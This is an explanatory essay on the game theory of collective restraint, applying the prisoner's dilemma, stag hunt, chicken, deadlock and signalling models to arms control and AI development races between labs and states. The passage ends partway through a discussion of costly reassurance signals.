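# Unilateral defection from collective restraint: why parties to an AI slowdown or an arms limit break ranks, and what follows

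## What collective restraint is, and the four games used to describe it

Collective restraint means that several parties hold back from an action each could take, whether by treaty, pledge or tacit understanding. Arms control is the familiar example, and proposed slowdowns in artificial intelligence development are similar. Suppose two AI developers are each about to start training a larger model, and either could delay training by six months. Each would be better off if both waited, because both would gain time for safety work and neither would lose ground to the other. But either could start training while the other waits.

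Starting the run while the other waits is called defection, a technical term that carries no blame. A party can defect openly, by withdrawing from the treaty or announcing that its pause is over. It can cheat, by training in secret while appearing to wait. Or it can refuse to join in the first place, which breaks no promise but still leaves the others facing a rival at full speed. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, treated joining a "self-restraining coalition" or staying out of it as an either-or choice, like whether to wear a helmet in an ice hockey game. He also noted that some such choices are visible by nature, such as resigning in protest, while people can hide or reveal others, such as carrying a loaded gun. Open exit is visible in the same way as a resignation, but cheating can be hidden like the gun, so the other parties can respond to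 it only after they find out.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Game theory reduces the situation to two choices per party, here called hold and race. Two parties therefore have four possible outcomes, and each party assigns every outcome a number, called its payoff. By convention, T (temptation) is what a party gets by racing while the other holds, R (reward) is what each gets if both hold, P (punishment) is what each gets if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what a party gets by holding while the other races. If the parties choose once, at the same time, only the order of these payoffs determines which game they are playing, so raising T from 5 to 50 doesn't change the game if the ranking stays the same.

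A choice is dominant if it is better for a party whatever the other party does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good, and every party may prefer a different outcome.

### Four orderings

The prisoner's dilemma ranks T above R above P above S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and with A's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

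| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival waits, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by waiting; if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the discovery of this game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row; the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent.

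Much of the writing on AI competition assumes the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating a limit on autonomous weapons with a rival state, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same payoff matrix to represent the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do), then argues that the matrix is wrong because racing isn't in a party's own interest.

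In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, R moves to the top. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can eat well if all of them keep their posts around a stag, but any of whom can run off after a rabbit. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0:

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer would rather hold than race, as long as it can count on its rival to hold. Neither choice is dominant now. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold and one in which both race, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, holding is the better choice if the chance that the other holds is above two in three. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the hunters' ranking to arms policy. A state in this position likes general disarmament best, then being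 armed while others are disarmed, then an arms race, and likes being the only one disarmed least. Such states can still end up in an arms race, even though they all rank general disarmament first.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, where the one who swerves loses face. It ranks T above R above S above P. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 in that order:

| | B holds | B races |
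|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, each developer most wants to race while its rival holds, but would rather hold than race if the rival is going to race anyway. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one races and the other holds. Unlike in the stag hunt, a party that expects its rival to race has a reason to hold. A reputation for never stopping is therefore useful, but two parties that both try to earn one may both race, which is the worst outcome for each. *GT-HarmBench* uses chicken to represent brinkmanship.

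Deadlock ranks T above P above R above S. With 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each developer would rather everyone raced than everyone waited. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it gives both parties the outcome they prefer (3 instead of 1), so they have no common interest for an agreement to protect. If even one party has this ranking, no agreement can benefit both.

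A deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma look alike from the outside because everybody races in both, which makes it hard to infer motives from behaviour. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) passes on the advice that an analyst who observes conflict should "think Deadlock" before puzzling over why the parties missed a mutual interest. This seems right. A company that says it would gladly stop if the others did is claiming to be in a game other than deadlock, and its racing is not evidence for or against that claim.

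The ranking can also change with the period the payoffs cover. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the one-round payoffs for unsafe and safe development are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock. But each unsafe round also adds to a player's own risk of losing everything at the end. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, two players who are always safe expect more in total than two who are always unsafe, even though unsafe development still has the higher payoff in each round.

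Which game the parties face can also depend on the size of the danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that play a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing ahead outweighs a shared risk of catastrophe, and a game with the two equilibria of the stag hunt if the risk outweighs the gain.

### When the game repeats

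Developers face the same choice again with each training run. To compare payoffs over time, let the discount factor d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a mathematics handout from Northwestern University, explains d either through an interest rate (money later is worth less than money now) or as a measure of patience. The factor d can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

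Now let both parties in the prisoner's dilemma follow a rule of permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim trigger: hold until the other races once, then race for ever. A party that keeps holding gets R in every round, which adds up to

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A party that breaks ranks gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Holding is at least as good as breaking ranks when the first sum is no smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

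d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A party that breaks ranks gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so it comes out ahead only if it discounts the later rounds heavily. At d = 0.8, holding is worth 15 and breaking ranks is worth 9. At d = 0.3, holding is worth about 4.3 and breaking ranks about 5.4, so the restraint fails.

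The retaliation doesn't have to last for ever. If each side races for only two rounds after a breach and then goes back to holding, the threshold rises to about 0.62, and with three rounds it is about 0.54. (The handout derives these values for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They carry over because there, too, one breach gains exactly as much as one round of punishment costs.)

Patience makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides racing in every round is also an equilibrium at any value of d, so if two very patient rivals start out racing, neither has a reason to stop on its own.

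The result also depends on there being no known last round. If both parties know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by racing in it. Since both will race in the last round anyway, the threat of doing so can't deter racing in the round before. They therefore race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The parties must also be able to detect breaches, because they can't retaliate against a training run they don't know about.

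AGI fits this picture badly, as Abraham and colleagues point out, because building it is a one-time event that ends the game. In their repeated version, nobody knows which round will be the last, but each carries some chance that AGI arrives and one country takes the larger prize. If that chance is small enough, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint, provided that the ordinary returns before AGI are better when both countries hold back than when both race. As the chance grows, the prize matters more and the threat of later punishment matters less. Repetition therefore helps most while AGI still seems far off, which is probably also when the parties see the least need for restraint.

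### More than two parties

When there are more than two parties, some may hold while others race. Schelling's extension of the prisoner's dilemma covers this case by making each party's payoff depend on how many others hold. Every party faces the same choice and the same payoffs. Each does better by racing, however many of the others hold, but each also does better when more of the others hold. The number k is the size of the smallest group whose members all do better by holding together than they would if nobody held, even though everyone outside the group races.

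Suppose ten developers each choose whether to hold back. Each one that does loses 5 by falling behind and gives each of the other nine a benefit of 2 by reducing the danger to them. If nobody holds back, everyone gets 0.

| Developers holding | Each holder gets | Each racer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 13 | none racing |

Here k is 4. Any developer gains 5 by racing, whatever the rest do, so a developer that leaves a group of ten raises its payoff from 13 to 18. The remaining nine drop from 13 to 11 each, still far better than the 0 they would get if they all gave up, so they may well resent the defector but carry on without it. If a developer leaves a group of four, the remaining three would each be better off if they all gave up. If they do, the defector's payoff falls from 1 to 0. One defection therefore does not have to end a collective restraint,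 and members of a group that is barely large enough may be less likely to leave than members of a big one, if they expect the group to collapse without them.

How newcomers affect k depends on the case. In whaling, Schelling observed, what matters is probably the number of vessels outside the agreement, because if enough of them hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers gains by restraint. With a lighthouse paid for by shipowners, by contrast, k of them can break even however many others use the light for free. Schelling also pointed out that the gain from staying out, a flat 5 in the table, may increase as the restrained group grows, because the fewer whales the others take, the more there are for a whaler who ignores the ration.

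The game also depends on who makes the decision. Schelling showed that if two equal blocs each choose for all their members, a many-party prisoner's dilemma can turn into any of four two-party games, only one of which is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments each control five of the ten developers. If both governments hold, every developer gets 13. If only one holds, its developers get 3 each and the other's get 10. If neither holds, they all get 0. Holding is now dominant for both governments (13 beats 10, and 3 beats 0), although each developer, left to itself, would race. A government counts the danger its five developers spare one another by holding, which a single developer ignores.

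### Three reasons to break ranks

Oye traces defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both temptation and fear, and Jervis likewise finds both offensive and defensive incentives in it. Comparing the payoffs separates these two motives, and deadlock adds a third. A party may race out of temptation because T is above R, so it gains by racing even when it is sure that the others will hold. It may race out of fear because P is above S, so it would rather be one of several racers than the only one that waited. In deadlock, it may race because it judges the restraint to be a mistake, since it ranks P above R and would turn down a halt even if everyone else kept to it.

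## The view that defection pays whatever the others do

The case for racing starts with how much the winner could gain. In a 2024 forecast that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out what this view requires. AGI must be feasible soon. Controlling it while competitors don't must give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. A country's safety must depend on who has that advantage, and the usual worry is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule permanent.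 Finally, some rival must be racing already, or be likely to start.

If the prize is large enough, a party may be tempted to defect even when it expects its rivals to wait, because their waiting makes the prize easier to win. Several other arguments make the prize look larger or the danger smaller. AGI that did what its makers intended might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and racing would bring those benefits sooner. Safety researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, in which case waiting would do little to improve safety. And if AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

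### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues reduce the dispute to four quantities. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less weight on reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting AGI that the other has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

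Suppose one country keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, the other raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

It also brings on the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than c and has the two equilibria of a stag hunt if G is smaller.

If the other country is already accelerating, both will suffer c whatever this one does, so accelerating gains it G with no further loss. Accelerating is therefore its best reply, however large c is.

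Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so that G is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and compare a cost of 10 with a cost of 40:

| What happens | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the other holds (T) | 74 | 44 |
| Both hold (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 20 |
| It holds, the other accelerates (S) | 26 | −4 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, when each could have had 60 if both had held. With a cost of 40, a country that expects its rival to hold gets 60 by holding and only 44 by accelerating. Joint restraint and a race are then both stable. Holding is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds is at least G/c, which is 0.6 here.

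A big prize alone doesn't produce a prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating raised the chance of being first only from 50 to 55 percent, G would be 4, and even the lower cost of 10 would make restraint stable. But if losing looks bad enough, racing can be dominant despite a serious danger. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. If losing is as bad as winning is good (A = 100, B = −100) and x stays at 0.2, G is 60. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe five times as bad as losing has an expected cost of 50, so racing is still dominant.

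The result also assumes that one racing country brings on the whole danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If one racer instead lowers both countries' payoffs by 10 and two racers lower them by 40, with A, B and x as in the table, then T is 74, R is 60, S is 26 and P is 20, which is the payoff order of chicken. A country now does better by holding if it expects its rival to race. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that view while assuming that a second racer adds no danger. Whether a country does better by defecting "whatever the others do" depends partly on how much danger the second racer adds, and there is no obvious reason to assume it adds none.

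### Trading safety for speed

Developers can often choose how much care to take, not only whether to hold back or race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between several teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

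For example, a team with capability 1.5 that takes full precautions scores 0.5. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.8 that sets its safety at 0.2 and scores 0.6. The winner has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

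The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the actual state of AI research, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the winner succeeds with probability s whoever it is, and the team gains e when the success is its own. On the other side, the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case disaster is now more likely by ε. Gain and loss balance when

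se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
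|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity means less danger in every row, which is an argument for sharing technology or merging projects. More teams mean more danger in this table, but extra teams can help if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than precautions. In that case, the teams that cut corners are the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

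Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team compensates by taking fewer precautions, and it sometimes wins because the others are weaker still. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much care it can take. At e = 1, a team that leads the runner-up by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Either kind of knowledge can carry the higher risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each knows only its own capability, 67 percent when each knows everyone's, and 50 percent when neither knows anything.

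In this result, the harm comes from knowing how capable developers' models are, so the result is not a case against inspections. If an inspector could confirm that a developer had stopped training without revealing how good its models were, the inspection would not supply that knowledge.

The figures also depend on assigning a disaster a value of zero. If a disaster counts as −1 and a success as 1, a winning team loses twice as much when its precautions fail, while the gain from beating a rival stays the same, so the safety level doubles. For five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

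### Adding market structure

In the Armstrong model, teams have no budget to allocate and can go faster only by dropping precautions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from safety to speed brings AGI sooner and improves the firm's chance of reaching it first, but raises the risk of doom. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

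They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, while below it a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing. They could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still see no gain in stopping alone.

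Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore raise that risk in a market with few firms, even if the same cap would lower it in a market with many.

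Adding competitors has mixed effects in other models. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if each added lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates. More competitors therefore mean more danger in most of these models, but not in all of them.

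Speed is a matter of degree in both newer models, so one firm's restraint can change what its rivals do, whereas in a strict prisoner's dilemma the rival races either way. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when three labs race and one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow only part of the way. They may even speed up after a small act of restraint if the commercial prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway.

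### Whether winning ends the game

The objection to relying on repetition in the case of AGI is that retaliation deters only a party that will still be exposed to it, and a country that has used its breach to win a decisive advantage would not be. That country would not need to be all-powerful, only far enough ahead that its lead kept growing whatever the others did.

The version of the RAND model that runs over time shows how much force this has. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect ordinary returns: C each if both keep to the baseline and D each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. When AGI does arrive, the countries receive the one-shot payoffs and the game is over. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive for the grim trigger, holding pays if

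c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

The left side is the harm from a breach, which consists of the shared danger and the ordinary returns lost over the rounds the countries can expect before AGI. The right side is the gain in the round of the breach, which is a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in that round and one round of higher returns if it doesn't.

With G = 24 and c = 10, the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma. With ordinary returns of C = 3, D = 1, F = 5 and E = 0 added, the threat of retaliation sustains restraint as long as p, the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, is below about 43 percent. If the gap between winner and loser is ten times as large (G = 240), p has to be below about 10 percent. Without the threat, restraint fails at any value of p in this example, because a country that could commit to accelerating would earn more both before AGI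 and when it arrived.

The certainty of an ending is therefore not enough to defeat cooperation. For the objection to work, a party must be able to bring about the ending through its own breach. In the RAND model, accelerating changes who is likely to get AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If accelerating also made AGI arrive sooner, restraint would be much more fragile. With G at 240 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each round, holding is worth 27 and breaking ranks 26.6, on top of the even share of the prize that both can expect. If accelerating doubled that chance to 20 percent, breaking ranks would be worth about 45.

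Even so, defection pays only if the others cannot interrupt the race once they learn of the breach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this condition would hold. A state that saw a rival about to gain lasting control over it would have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's data centres or even attack them with missiles. It could also make up much of the gap by stealing the leading model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. They rated AI companies' security in 2025 at about two or three on a five-step scale, where five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers, and expected no quick fix. These threats make a clean win harder, but a race that stops only because one nuclear power bombs another's data centres is itself a catastrophe, and they list preventive war among the dangers of racing.

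Winning would not end the danger for the winner either. Most of the catastrophes on that list can happen even if AGI obeys its makers. Someone may misuse it, or people may gradually hand over control to AI systems because competition rewards those who do. A later, more powerful system may be misaligned even if the first was not. A winner that has to keep guarding against these outcomes has less freedom to use its lead than the word "decisive" suggests.

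### How large the prize is

The other requirement is a prize that settles the contest permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that progress may be more continuous than people who expect such a prize tend to assume, with no threshold beyond which a country dominates everyone just below it. If AI capability rises through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on producing weapons such as drones in large numbers, and building the factories takes time even with a better model. The winner would therefore need a long lead, which may be hard to get. If additional computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, the leader has to work harder for each step than its followers do. The followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's.

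Writers in Lawfare make a similar case against the idea of a race. They argue that military AI has no finish line and that a country that pushes ahead often speeds up its competitors, because others quickly copy AI knowledge. In the commercial market, they see few network effects (advantages from having the most users) to protect the first entrant. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long so they can learn from rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. In the RAND model's terms, all of this brings B closer to A.

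The reply is that past patterns of catching up may not last. If AI systems can find more efficient ways to train their successors, the leader's next model will find still better ones, and the lead may widen even as extra data and computing power yield smaller gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this could produce a substantial lead, depending on whether such improvements become harder to find with each step, which they consider a key uncertainty. Nobody can settle that question by looking at earlier technologies, because none of them did research on its own successor.

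Racing can also be tempting without a decisive prize. In Gan's model of three labs, a one-year lead over two tied rivals only raises a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize to 55 percent, from 33 percent when all three are tied. Every lab also keeps a separate stake in the industry if no catastrophe happens. Even so, the labs put half of their computing power into capability research. They get from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes the best human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months at the pace that is best for all three.

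Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at that speed, so the model can't show that real labs are in such a contest. It does show that a fairly mild contest could be enough to make them race that fast, given his other assumptions, which include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the model, the value of a head start also affects the labs' pace even when it is well short of total victory. If a head start counts for half as much, the labs put only 8 percent of their computing power into research and take about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent.

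Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore count more against the claim that repetition can't help than against the claim that racing is tempting. A moderate prize can tempt a lab to break ranks, but the losers stay in business and can respond. The labs in Gan's model cannot respond, because each picks one share of computing power for research at the start and keeps it to the end.

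## The view that parties defect out of fear

A party may break ranks even though it does not want a lead and would wait if it could count on the others to wait too. Its payoffs are those of the stag hunt, and it races only because it fears being the only one to wait.

Jervis gives an example of how this fear can distort a decision. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but would otherwise be no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

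### The security dilemma

Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be for attack. The British often overlooked that their own navy already threatened German colonies and trade.

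The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis combines the two into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can react slowly and all be fairly safe |
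| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly safe |

Beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the facts. Europe's leaders before 1914 thought they were in the top left corner, so they raced to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defence, and Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the bottom right corner if its leaders had understood their own technology. A mistaken belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest could start a race as easily as a correct one.

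People disagree about which corner AI belongs in. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison. No country can block a nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can still retaliate, so Jervis treats secure retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Missiles on submarines make retaliation secure as long as rivals can't find the submarines. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could find them, and that autonomous weapons might disable the command systems needed for retaliation. Nuclear powers could move closer to hair-trigger alert if they merely thought a rival had such abilities.

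Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence and arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. If both conditions hold, AI belongs in the left column. People who expect gradual progress, or who think military strength depends more on factories than on models, have reason to place it further right.

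It is no easier to say which of Jervis's rows AI belongs in, because offensive and defensive systems can be hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems. A state that wanted superintelligence only to avoid being dominated would build much the same system as one that wanted to dominate. Katzke and Futerman do expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That isn't Jervis's distinction, but it may be enough for a ban, because inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the project was for. It would help less with a slowdown of the models that companies train for commercial use.

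### How much trust holding requires

The two-in-three threshold for the stag hunt in the opening section (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) comes from a general formula. Let q be the chance that the other party holds. Holding is worth qR + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Holding is at least as good when

q ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

P − S is what a party loses by holding when the other races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when the other holds. If S gets worse and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises:

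| S | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 67% |
| −2 | 80% |
| −8 | 91% |
| −18 | 95% |

Both parties prefer joint restraint in every row, but in the last row each needs to be almost certain that the other will hold back too. If S stands for the loss of national independence, a 10 percent doubt about the other party's restraint can be enough to start a race that neither wants.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A developer that is behind may be in a similar position. That would fit the finding from the AI race experiment mentioned earlier that falling behind drives unsafe development.

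Anything that makes S less bad lowers the threshold. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding whether to trust it. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about whether the country could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents thought its margin of safety was large enough, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

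A state can also make its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a country that doesn't fear a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. An AI equivalent might be a guarantee that whoever builds AGI first will share its benefits. Such a guarantee would be hard to make, because the loser would have to be able to believe it even after losing.

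### How a small doubt spreads

So far q has been a given number, but each party's estimate of it depends on what it thinks the other expects. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show how this can turn a small doubt into a certain arms race. Two states each decide once whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that doesn't build loses d if the other does. A state that builds bears a cost c, and gains μ if the other doesn't build. The cost includes political and moral considerations as well as money, and each state knows only its own cost.

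A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does. All other states would rather hold, provided the other holds too. If p is the chance that the other builds, building is worth (1 − p)μ − c and holding is worth −pd, so a state builds if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5 percent of possible rivals always build. A state that expects 5 percent to build will also build if its own cost is below 0.88, which raises the share of builders to 11 percent. If states expect 11 percent to build, the share rises to 18 percent, and repeating this reasoning raises it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Two states with costs of 7 therefore both build and lose 7 each, although they would have lost nothing if neither had built.

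Baliga and Sjöström find that this happens for certain if, for every cost c, the share of states with a lower cost is at least c/d. An even spread of costs always meets this condition in their model. The chain can stop if states with low costs are rare. Suppose the chance of a cost below c is (c/8)² instead of c/8, and μ is larger, so that 5 percent of states still always build. The share of builders can then settle at about 12 percent, although everybody building is still an equilibrium if everybody expects it. The same number of committed racers can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending largely on how many other states are close to being committed racers, because those states react first.

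The spread also requires both sides to be in doubt. In the first example, if everyone knew that one state's cost was above 0.88, that state and any rival outside the 5 percent could both hold back.

### When talk is enough

A state may not be able to convey this by talking. Every state in the model wants its rival to hold, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to sound peaceful. Some heads of AI companies said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, but both sincere and insincere developers would say that.

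Even so, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which free, non-binding talk prevents almost all arms races if states that always build are rare enough. Each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk. States with high building costs truthfully say "dove". States with the lowest costs, including all those that always build, falsely say "dove" too. Those in between say "hawk".

If both states say "dove", those that meant it refrain from building arms and those that lied build them. If one says "dove" and the other "hawk", both build. If both say "hawk", both refrain, because each has revealed that it is fairly tough but not so tough that it always builds. These in-between states care most about matching what their rival does, so they accept more arms races in return for knowing what the rival will do.

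Their honesty also helps the sincere doves. Once the in-between states have identified themselves as hawks, few of the states still calling themselves doves have low costs, apart from the rare liars. A sincere dove can then risk holding, and the chain of suspicion stops. If every state said "dove", the word would carry no information and everyone would build. Talk is also useless if both states are known to prefer racing whatever the other does, because neither has any doubt to resolve.

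### Gestures that cost something

Gestures can reveal more than words if an untrustworthy state loses more by making them than a trustworthy one does. Andrew Kydd built the best-known model of such reassurance. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests it. Two states meet twice, with less at stake the first time. Each is either benign, with stag hunt payoffs (R = 2, T = 1, P = 0, S = −1), or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, and the same P and S). Both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the hostile type would rather exploit a rival than cooperate with it.

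Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. If they met only once, even two benign states would race, since with these payoffs holding requires 50 percent. Now let the first meeting have the same payoffs multiplied by a number α:

- If α is below 0.4, a hostile state has a reason to hold at first as well. It gives up a small gain for the chance to exploit its rival when more is at stake.
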